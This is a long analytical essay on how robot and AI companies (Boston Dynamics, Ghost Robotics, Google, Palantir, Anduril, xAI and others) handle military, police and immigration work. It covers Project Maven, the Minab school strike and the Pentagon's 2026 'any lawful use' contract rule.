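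Boston Dynamics allows unarmed military work. *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities*, which explains the company's pledge, commits it to working with police, fire brigades and "military or government agencies charged with keeping the public safe". It lists inspecting unexploded ordnance and suspicious packages among Spot's uses. Boston Dynamics also announced its support for a Massachusetts bill against armed robots, but the bill exempted the US military.

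The pledge provides for no inspections or penalties, and Unitree's case shows how little it can guarantee. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying Chinese troops on an exercise. Unitree may not have broken the pledge. An army can buy robots from a dealer and attach the guns itself, and a company that sells to a dealer can easily keep a promise to review customers' plans "when possible." Unitree's Go2 launched at $1,600, about a fiftieth of the price of a Spot, so someone who wants an expendable robot to carry a gun has little reason to buy from Boston Dynamics.

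### Ghost Robotics

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company that also makes four-legged robots, has taken the opposite position. It sells mainly to militaries, and the US Air Force has used its Vision 60 to patrol bases. At an Army trade show in October 2021, a Vision 60 appeared with a SWORD Defense Systems rifle on its back. Ghost's chief executive at the time said that the company did not make the weapons and that military customers could decide how to use the robots. In 2024, the US Army tested a Vision 60 armed with a rifle in Saudi Arabia.

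Ghost lets its customers mount rifles on its robots, while Boston Dynamics forbids it. Early military money cannot explain this difference, because both companies had it. DARPA funded Boston Dynamics, and Army research money helped start Ghost. Gavin Kenneally, a founder of Ghost, had worked at the University of Pennsylvania on a project that the Army Research Laboratory funded. Martina reports, citing a former US defense technology official and three of the researchers, that the same project fed into Unitree's designs. Unitree got the ideas without the funding, so it is weaker evidence of how a funder affects a company.

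Ghost's ownership does not explain the difference either, because LIG Nex1, a South Korean missile maker, bought 60% of the company only in 2024, about three years after the rifle appeared. A more likely reason is that Ghost's customers were soldiers, and a ban on weapons would have put them off.

### Hyundai, tanks and immigration agents

Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, agreed in December 2020 to buy 80% of Boston Dynamics at a valuation of $1.1 billion. When the sale closed in June 2021, three of the group's companies paid $660 million for 60% and its chairman, Chung Euisun, personally bought another 20%, according to The Investor. SoftBank kept the remaining 20%.

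Hyundai is in the arms business through its company Hyundai Rotem, which makes the K2 tank. In August 2025 Rotem signed a contract worth about $6.5 billion to supply 180 of the tanks to Poland. It also makes an unmanned ground vehicle that can carry a machine gun. In 2024 Rotem, working with Boston Dynamics' rival Rainbow Robotics, supplied four-legged robots to the South Korean army for trials.

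The ban on arming Spot did not weaken after Hyundai bought Boston Dynamics in 2021, which suggests that owners do not simply pass on their attitudes. The company led the 2022 pledge 16 months after the sale, and the ban was still in its terms at the end of 2025. One possible reason is that Hyundai gives up very little, because it can sell weapons through Rotem while keeping the Boston Dynamics brand separate from them for customers in factories, warehouses and, eventually, shops. The group's tolerance for the ban therefore does not reveal much about its values.

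Boston Dynamics' military and police business is still small compared with its ambitions in industry, but it has become contentious. On August 27, 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, posted a plan to buy $1 million to $2 million worth of Spot robots and accessories. Cox (2026), in *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots*, quotes the stated purpose as "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that might endanger staff. ICE did not plan to seek competing bids and listed Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, as the place of performance, according to Popa (2026), in *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs*. By late September, ICE had a contract to use Spot to search hazardous areas such as tunnels at the Mexican border, according to Terpstra (2026), in *New records detail ICE’s plan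 for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*.

Spot's terms clearly allow searching an empty tunnel, but campaigners in Massachusetts worry about other uses. In their petition, *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug*, they warn that the robots could spy on people, spray them with irritants and knock down doors. They say ICE bought four of the robots, and they ask the state to take back the company's $25 million tax credit. Organizers called a rally at the company's headquarters for October 20, and one of them promised in *Robodogs* to continue until Boston Dynamics "terminates ICE's license".

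Spraying people with irritants would break Boston Dynamics' rules on harm and weapons, and the company could then end the license. Surveillance is harder to stop this way because the company bars uses that violate privacy and civil rights laws, but not surveillance itself. If ICE only does what it has announced, the standard terms give Boston Dynamics no obvious grounds to switch the robots off. The terms do require ICE, as a law enforcement customer, to publish a use policy before the first delivery, unless the contract waives this requirement.

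The sale is hard to explain if Boston Dynamics does whatever protects its public image. Estimates of its market value range from 50 to 100 trillion won (roughly $37 billion to $74 billion) and depend on factory robots, so an order of at most $2 million is hardly enough to justify provoking a protest outside the office. Managers may not have expected the backlash, or they may think factory owners care whether a robot dog has a gun but not who else buys it.

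Financial pressure may matter more in the next few years. Boston Dynamics lost 528.4 billion won ($393 million) in 2025 and nearly 1.7 trillion won over five years (KSL, *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says*). In 2021, Hyundai promised to list the company within four years. It missed that deadline, which gave SoftBank the right to make Hyundai buy its remaining shares. SoftBank used that right in 2026, and Hyundai confirmed in July that it would buy the last 9.65% (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*). Chung planned to raise his stake to 25% (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*). A senior Hyundai executive told Reuters in September that a listing in 2027 was unlikely, and one analyst expected it in 2029 or 2030.

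The US Army ran a competition in 2026 to explore military uses for humanoids (Terrill, 2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*). A large order for unarmed Atlas robots would tempt a company with these losses, and the 2022 pledge would not prevent it from accepting.

### New owners or a new market

Boston Dynamics' ban on weapons may reflect the values of the owners who replaced the Pentagon as its source of funding, or it may have resulted from selling robots to civilians.

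The events of December 2013 best support the first reading. Boston Dynamics had sought military contracts for years, and the policy changed as soon as Google took over, before there was a civilian product to protect. By 2022, after Google had sold the company, Boston Dynamics was again offering to work with the military, which also fits this reading. But this evidence concerns military contracts rather than weapons. Google's 2013 statement did not mention weapons, and the later ban on weapons does not exclude military customers.

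The timing suggests that the market, rather than ownership, explains the ban itself. SoftBank bought the company in 2017, but the ban appeared in 2019, with the first leases of Spot. That gap alone would be weak evidence, because a company with no customers doesn't need rules about what customers may do. The stronger evidence is that the company extended its ban into an industry pledge in 2022, after Hyundai, which makes tanks, took over in 2021. The pledge also followed embarrassing publicity about armed robots, and Perry's concern about trust in 2020 was commercial.

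The engineers may also have disliked weapons all along. The company says it has "long opposed" arming its robots, and the pack mule, test mannequin and rescue robot it built for DARPA are consistent with that. If so, civilian sales gave them a reason to write down a rule they already followed. There is no public record of Boston Dynamics turning down a large contract for an armed robot, so it is hard to tell whether the company opposes arming robots on principle or because doing so helps it sell to civilian customers such as breweries.

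## Project Maven and Google's pledge not to build weapons

When Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013, a spokesperson said Google would not become a military contractor in its own right. In September 2017 it signed a contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone video. Employees who learned of the contract protested, and in June 2018 Google decided not to renew it and published a list of AI applications, including weapons, that it would not pursue. Google deleted the list in February 2025. By then Maven had become a major US targeting system built around another company's software.

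### The problem with drone video

By 2017 US drones were recording far more video than the military could watch. Allen (2017), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes teams of analysts working around the clock to get through a fraction of one drone's footage. Much of their work was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet, and nobody looked at most of the data. Still, after a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where they had gone next.

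On April 26, 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed a memo setting up a small team to apply AI to the problem. The team was to start with software for "object detection, classification, and alerts", according to Breaking Defense (2017). Project Maven's six founding members were not AI experts, so they depended on companies and universities. The US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* gives the immediate goal as recognizing 38 classes of objects relevant to the fight against the Islamic State. People first had to label more than 150,000 images by hand so the software could learn what each class looked like from above.

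The Pentagon presented Project Maven as a cautious start. Allen writes that outside experts had advised it to pick a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". But in the same speech he said that people and computers would together improve "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Both statements can be true, because software that draws a box around a pickup truck does not select it as a target, but an analyst may use the box to find a truck that the air force then bombs.

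### What Google expected from the contract

Google worked on Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, who put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months.

Black also wrote that, as the program grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept read this as Google's expected revenue, though it could also mean the Pentagon's total spending on Maven. Either way, Google's sales staff saw the contract mainly as a way into a larger market. Black described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's plans for cloud computing, apparently referring to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up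 the security certification Google needed to compete for such work, which she called "priceless".

Google's managers worried about publicity from the start. Fei-Fei Li, then the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the deal would be "red meat to the media" and did not want a story about Google "secretly building AI weapons". Black thought the news would leak eventually and suggested announcing the deal on Google's own terms, but the company did not. The contract barred press releases without both sides' consent, and most employees knew nothing about the project for about five months.

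Maven's first algorithms reached analysts working against the Islamic State in December 2017. Google probably did not build them, because its internal timeline said air force analysts would start testing its tools in June 2018.

### The protest

Word of the contract spread inside Google in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. Nearly 4,000 of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. About a dozen employees resigned, which Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

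The people who resigned had several reasons. Some thought humans rather than AI should do work that might lead to someone's death, and some thought Google should not work for the military at all. Others were more upset by executives no longer listening to staff, or by unrelated matters such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. One told Gizmodo that Google was not a "little machine-learning startup" in need of clients and could easily afford to stay out.

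Google replied that the software only flagged images for human review, and that it would save lives and spare people tedious work. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The company also said it was just providing open-source software, which the military could use with or without Google's help. The leaked timeline makes that last claim look incomplete, because the military was also getting the work of Google's engineers, which didn't come with the open-source code. The engineers had visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use the tools, and they were continually improving the product, including its user interface, with the military's help.

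On June 1, Greene told employees that Google would let the contract lapse when it ended in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). This was a concession, but less than the petition had asked for, since Google would finish the work and had not ruled out other military work.

Google also kept some ties to Maven. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of the workloads on Google's ordinary cloud servers, but without Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

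### What the AI Principles ruled out

In *AI at Google: our principles*, which chief executive Sundar Pichai announced on June 7, 2018, Google set out seven general objectives and then listed what it would not design or deploy:

- "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm", although Google could go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- Weapons, and any other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of causing injury to people or directly facilitating it
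- Technology that collects or uses information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms"
- Anything with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

Google also said it would continue to work with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A later version of the document, Google's *AI Principles*, added a warning that "this list may evolve".

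The list might not have banned Maven. Software that labels vehicles in a video is not itself a weapon, and Google had already described its purpose as saving lives. A critic could reply that the military was using the labels to find people to attack, which directly facilitates injury. Google's lawyers could answer that the help was indirect because an analyst and a commander each had to make a decision before anyone fired. Google never had to settle the question because it was already leaving the project, but managers who wanted to renew the contract could probably have argued that the wording allowed it. Fortune (2018) noted when the principles came out that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose".

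The surveillance clause was even vaguer, because Google did not say which internationally accepted norms it meant. Such norms are hard to identify, since governments routinely spy on foreigners and many monitor their own citizens through cameras and phone records. Fortune also pointed out that the United States was rewriting many norms at the time. The clause would probably allow a drone to follow a suspected insurgent for a week, or police to run a camera network like those dozens of countries already have.

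Under the principles, Google's reviewers also had to consider whether the company was supplying general-purpose tools or building something for a particular customer. This criterion favored cloud computing, in which Google rents out servers and standard software and the customer decides what to run on them. The 2019 arrangement for Maven followed the same logic. Google's engineers stopped writing object-detection software for the Pentagon, but another company could run its own Maven software on Google's machines.

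### Back to defense and security work

Google withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's $10 billion JEDI contract in October 2018. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. The withdrawal is the best evidence that the principles cost Google business, but the missing certifications weaken that evidence. Google was also unlikely to win, because the Pentagon planned to choose a single company and Google was not the favorite. Giving up that small chance was much easier than giving up a contract it already held.

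The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which it divided among several suppliers. Google bid this time, and in December 2022 it won a place alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Google's list of forbidden applications was still in force and unchanged, but the company now had more of the necessary certifications and could win some of the business without beating Amazon and Microsoft outright.

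In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Israel's finance ministry said the services would be available to the defense establishment. Google has said the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. Both statements can be true, since an army also uses computers for work such as running payrolls and hospitals. But a customer that has bought computing power and ready-made image analysis can build a surveillance tool without further help from Google, and Google may not be able to tell. A lawyer for the finance ministry said the terms also prevented the companies from shutting off service or refusing it to particular parts of the government.

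Some employees campaigned against Nimbus for years, and in April 2024 a group of them held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people, saying they had disrupted the workplace, and kept the contract.

### The end of the list

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole section on applications it would not pursue. In a blog post the same day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, did not mention the old promises. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). They wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

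This is a reasonable argument against a complete ban on weapons. Under the old list, Google might have had to refuse to help a democracy under attack aim its air defenses, at least if they targeted piloted aircraft as well as missiles. It is a much weaker argument for dropping the other promises. Democracies can lead in AI without surveillance that violates accepted norms or technology whose purpose contravenes human rights, and Hassabis and Manyika did not explain why Google needed to stop ruling these out.

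The new principles still mention human rights. According to *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Google used to say that it would not design or deploy certain technologies, and now promises due diligence to "align with user goals, social responsibility", international law and human rights. The center calls this reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, since critics can still hold Google to international law, but the new wording doesn't name any product that Google would refuse to build.

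Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said removing the weapons language meant that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people" (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, argued in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google should honor its earlier commitments and put preventing harm ahead of profit.

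Critics also noted that the change came two weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The new administration may have made the change easier to announce, but it can't explain the whole shift, because Google had returned to the Pentagon's cloud business more than two years earlier. The old list would have become a much bigger obstacle in 2026, when Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

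### Maven under Palantir

Palantir, which makes data analysis software for governments and companies, took on Maven work after Google left. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, was one of Palantir's early investors. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, radar and text reports in a single display, and detection software from several contractors picks out vehicles and people. Maven, which began as a tool for counting trucks, now helps commanders decide what to strike.

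An early use of Maven shows how directly object detection could contribute to killing. In 2019, seven months after Google's contract ended, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes how Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed two men and maimed a third, who told NPR that they were farm workers going home from an olive press. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

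Nobody would have discussed attacking that vehicle if the software had not found it, though one could still say that the software contributed only indirectly, because a commander chose to attack. Google's engineers had also worked on detecting objects in drone video, and some of the employees who resigned had feared this kind of outcome.

Maven had also reached Somalia by December 2017. In her analysis, Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there and reported that harm rose after its introduction. But the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the increase could have had other causes, such as a more aggressive bombing campaign.

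The system spread quickly through the rest of the military. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with formal long-term status and funding, by the end of the fiscal year. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September.

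The war with Iran drove much of that growth. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours of the first US and Israeli attacks on February 28, 2026. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that Maven supported almost all US strikes.

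### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Just Security reports at least 165 dead. A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and had relied on outdated intelligence.

The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images later confirmed that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, painted in bright colors and given playgrounds. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a tool that was not linked to the military's official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized by The Decoder. Officers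 reviewed the site several times afterward, but no one updated the database.

There were also more general warnings. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated requests to recheck old intelligence on targets in Iran, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Press reports disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike on a school in Iran. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. They say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site that had probably been on a US target list for years. They also say human reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise describes failures throughout the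 process, from maintaining the data to carrying out the attack. It reports that Anthropic's Claude, then part of Maven, apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target.

Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven. The French site Developpez covered that report under a headline that attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, but its summary is more careful and lists overuse of the system as one contributing factor. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

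Palantir could be right about the software and the investigators right about how people used it. Maven may have worked as intended and passed along a target that humans had mislabeled years before. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues roughly that AI moved bad intelligence into operations faster and left fewer chances to check it, though it did not necessarily create that intelligence. A staff that prepares a thousand strikes a day may trust the database instead of looking up a recent photograph of each building, as it might if it prepared only ten.

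Only the military has the details needed to determine whether this happened in Minab, such as how long the last reviewers spent on the site, which images they saw and whether Maven showed them how old those images were. The Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by November 26, 2026, so nobody outside the military could yet say with confidence how much Maven contributed.

### Did the protest work?

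A few thousand Google employees made the company give up its Project Maven contract, which its sales staff had hoped would lead to much larger ones. Their protest also led Google to publicly pledge not to build AI weapons, a policy that lasted almost seven years. The pledge probably influenced Google's decision to leave the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract. Many of the protesters wanted above all not to take part in drone warfare themselves, and while the policy lasted, Google's AI engineers largely did not have to.

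The protest did little or nothing to stop Maven. The first algorithms were in use before most Google employees had heard of the program, and a month after the news broke, the Pentagon gave it another $100 million. Amazon had been a contender for the same contract and already handled some Maven workloads. The Pentagon still had plenty of other suppliers after Google left, and by 2026 the program was far larger than anything described in Black's emails.

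The leaked emails are about revenue, certification and publicity, and they give little reason to think that Google would have pressed for safeguards if it had stayed on Maven. One could still argue that its departure made the project more dangerous, because a supplier with a nervous workforce might have asked for them. A warning that the newest image of a building is seven years old, for example, would be easy to add, but Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

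Private investors funded Google's growth, and its founders held a majority of the votes both when the company pledged not to build weapons and when it dropped the pledge, so neither the source of its funding nor its ownership can explain the change. Palantir fits better with the idea that early funders matter, since it had intelligence funding from the start and took over Maven without a revolt comparable to Google's. Amazon also wanted the work, though it had no such background.

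The money at stake and employees' leverage explain more. Maven brought Google about $10 million a year, less than 0.01 percent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue, so Google lost little by giving in. Employees could also organize fairly easily. One who resigned over Maven told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that Google later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs have since weakened employees' position. When about a thousand employees signed a letter against the classified agreement in 2026, several of Google's competitors had already accepted similar terms, and Google kept the deal.

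## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule and the companies that work under it

In 2026 several companies, including Google, opened their models to any lawful military use, a permission the Pentagon had begun to ask of every AI supplier. By May the Pentagon had announced classified-network agreements with eight companies. Some of them had sold to military and intelligence agencies for decades, while Google and OpenAI had once published rules against weapons or military work.

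### What the Pentagon buys

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok. According to CDAO (2025), the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps with little supervision.

The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on where AI was heading, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

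All four contracts list "autonomous systems" as an area in which the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits some of the companies say they have placed on military use. The phrase is weak evidence by itself, since it also covers unarmed cargo drones. But the contracts show that the companies were advising the Pentagon on how to use AI before the argument over limits became public.

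Most Pentagon staff encounter these models on GenAI.mil, a website for sensitive but unclassified work. It opened on December 9, 2025 with a version of Gemini, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Hegseth wrote to the workforce that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). More than 1.3 million people used the site in its first five months.

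ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on August 31, 2026. Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, until the dispute over limits on its use (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Much of the work on the portal is clerical, such as filling in travel forms.

The new rule first caused trouble over GenAI.mil. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic that it would have to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" to put Claude on the site, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The demand was a negotiating position at that point, and it became policy a few months later.

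### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

Hegseth set the policy in a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8, 2026.

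The rest of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of public release, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not found in statute. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend). A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, objects that this turns oversight into something officials can bargain away, and that the contract clause moves responsibility for managing risk from the vendor to the government.

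The clause permits any lawful use, even one that conflicts with current policy. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and no statute forbids autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. She added that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. A company that accepts "any lawful use" without further conditions has therefore probably accepted autonomous weapons and at least some forms of domestic mass surveillance.

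### Who should decide

The government argues that these choices belong to people whom voters can remove. Congress writes the laws, the president commands the military, and officers answer to both, while nobody elected the managers of an AI company. On February 27, 2026, Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), an essay critical of the military's dependence on Silicon Valley, quotes a remark by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that the military's rules cannot be in the hands of one private company.

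A targeting system may contain models from several vendors, and an officer in the middle of an operation can hardly check which vendor's policy covers the next request. Vendors can also change their policies. If a private company could withdraw permission in wartime, it would have a power over the military that few people of any politics would want it to have.

That power differs from the freedom not to sell. A company that refuses a use before signing does not command anyone, because the Pentagon can buy from another company. Even the court that ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 agreed that the department may choose its vendors.

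The appeal to elected officials would also be stronger if more of them could read the contracts. Warren complained in July 2026 that the department had told Congress almost nothing about its latest AI agreements, despite earlier requests. When officials act in secret, their own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and neither courts nor voters are likely to hear of a doubtful case. Congress has also left the main questions open, and "any lawful use" allows uses that it has never considered. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) observed in April that the companies' red lines remain open to loopholes unless Congress passes new laws.

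### The eight companies

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to run commercial AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". SpaceX was included because it had taken over xAI.

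The eight companies have little in common apart from this customer. Oracle took its name from a CIA project in the 1970s, and Nvidia began with chips for video games. Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, had not yet released a model to the public. The companies also sell different things, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the computing that other companies' models run on.

The announcement made the deals look more finished than they were. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026), and Oracle did not join until hours after the first press release. The Pentagon did not give prices or delivery dates.

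The terms probably differ from company to company. The department says the companies agreed to "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. But a person familiar with one unnamed company's agreement told the Associated Press that it calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semiautonomously (WTOP, 2026). Nvidia's agreement gives the Pentagon "far greater license" than earlier AI deals, according to a Bloomberg story in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Google's agreement is reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's.

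Outsiders cannot yet compare the companies' agreements. None of the xAI or Google documents that The Intercept obtained has a section on oversight. OpenAI's has one, but the government blacked it out completely. The agreements may differ, or the government may not yet have released xAI's and Google's classified-network agreements. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had signed the same language, and she pressed companies on the list to publish their contracts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026).

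Michael's public reason for signing so many suppliers was that any one of them might fall behind. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him calling it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". This reasoning is sensible, since the best model changes every few months. But one official briefed on the talks told Bloomberg that the department also wanted to avoid depending on any one "set of limitations", and having several suppliers serves that aim too.

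When several suppliers' models run on the same network, the department is in practice held only to the contractual limits of the most permissive supplier. For example, an intelligence unit might want a model to go through location data bought from brokers and build profiles of people in several American cities, and the department's lawyers might approve the plan. If one supplier's contract forbids this but another's does not, the unit can send the job to the second supplier's model, so the stricter company's limit changes only which model does the work.

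Hegseth's memorandum makes this kind of switching easier because it also requires AI systems to have parts that a third party can replace without the main contractor's help. Switching still takes time. In September 2026, more than six months after the break with Anthropic, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He added that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

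### Palantir and Anduril

Palantir got some early money from the CIA's venture fund but far more from private investors. Its published limits mostly concern which customers it will accept. In the prospectus for its 2020 stock listing, Palantir ruled out working with the Chinese Communist Party and said it generally avoided customers whose actions conflicted with its support for Western liberal democracies and their allies.

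In the same prospectus, chief executive Alex Karp argued that Silicon Valley's engineers know no more than other people about "how society should be organized or what justice requires". On this view, a software company should pick a side and let that side's institutions decide. Palantir's main safeguard is therefore a tool for customers, who can use its software to restrict who sees which data and log who has viewed it. This helps an agency that wants to follow its own rules, but it does not prevent an agency's leaders from doing something harmful and legal.

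Palantir has also set a few limits on particular uses. Karp said in 2017 that it would refuse to build a registry of Muslims. For years it also distinguished its work for criminal investigators at ICE, the immigration agency, from the work of ICE's deportation branch. Critics never found that distinction convincing, and in April 2025 Palantir took a contract of about $30 million for software that helps ICE select and track people for deportation. So a company backed by intelligence money gave up a limit when the government wanted more, as Google had with its weapons pledge.

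Anduril has less to give up under the rule, because a ban on weapons would exclude its main products. It builds surveillance towers, attack drones and an uncrewed fighter jet. Palmer Luckey, who had sold the headset maker Oculus to Facebook, founded the company in 2017 with several former Palantir employees. Its early money came from venture capital rather than the military, but the founders always meant to sell to the government. During the Maven protests, Luckey and his co-founder Trae Stephens wrote in the Washington Post that technology companies should stop shunning the military.

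Luckey defends autonomous weapons partly on moral grounds. In a 2025 talk he compared them with land mines, which cannot distinguish a school bus from a tank, and argued that there is no virtue in refusing to build a more discriminating weapon. That is a fair point against a simple ban, but it depends on the weapon being more discriminating and on the military using the improvement to spare civilians rather than to attack more targets. He has also said that Anduril's weapons have a kill switch that lets a human operator intervene. Much like Karp, he thinks the elected government should decide whom to arm.

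### xAI and Meta

xAI came to the same position from a civilian start. Musk founded it in 2023 with private money, and in February 2026 it agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. The agreement caused little public debate, which is a little odd given Musk's history. In 2018 he signed a pledge, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

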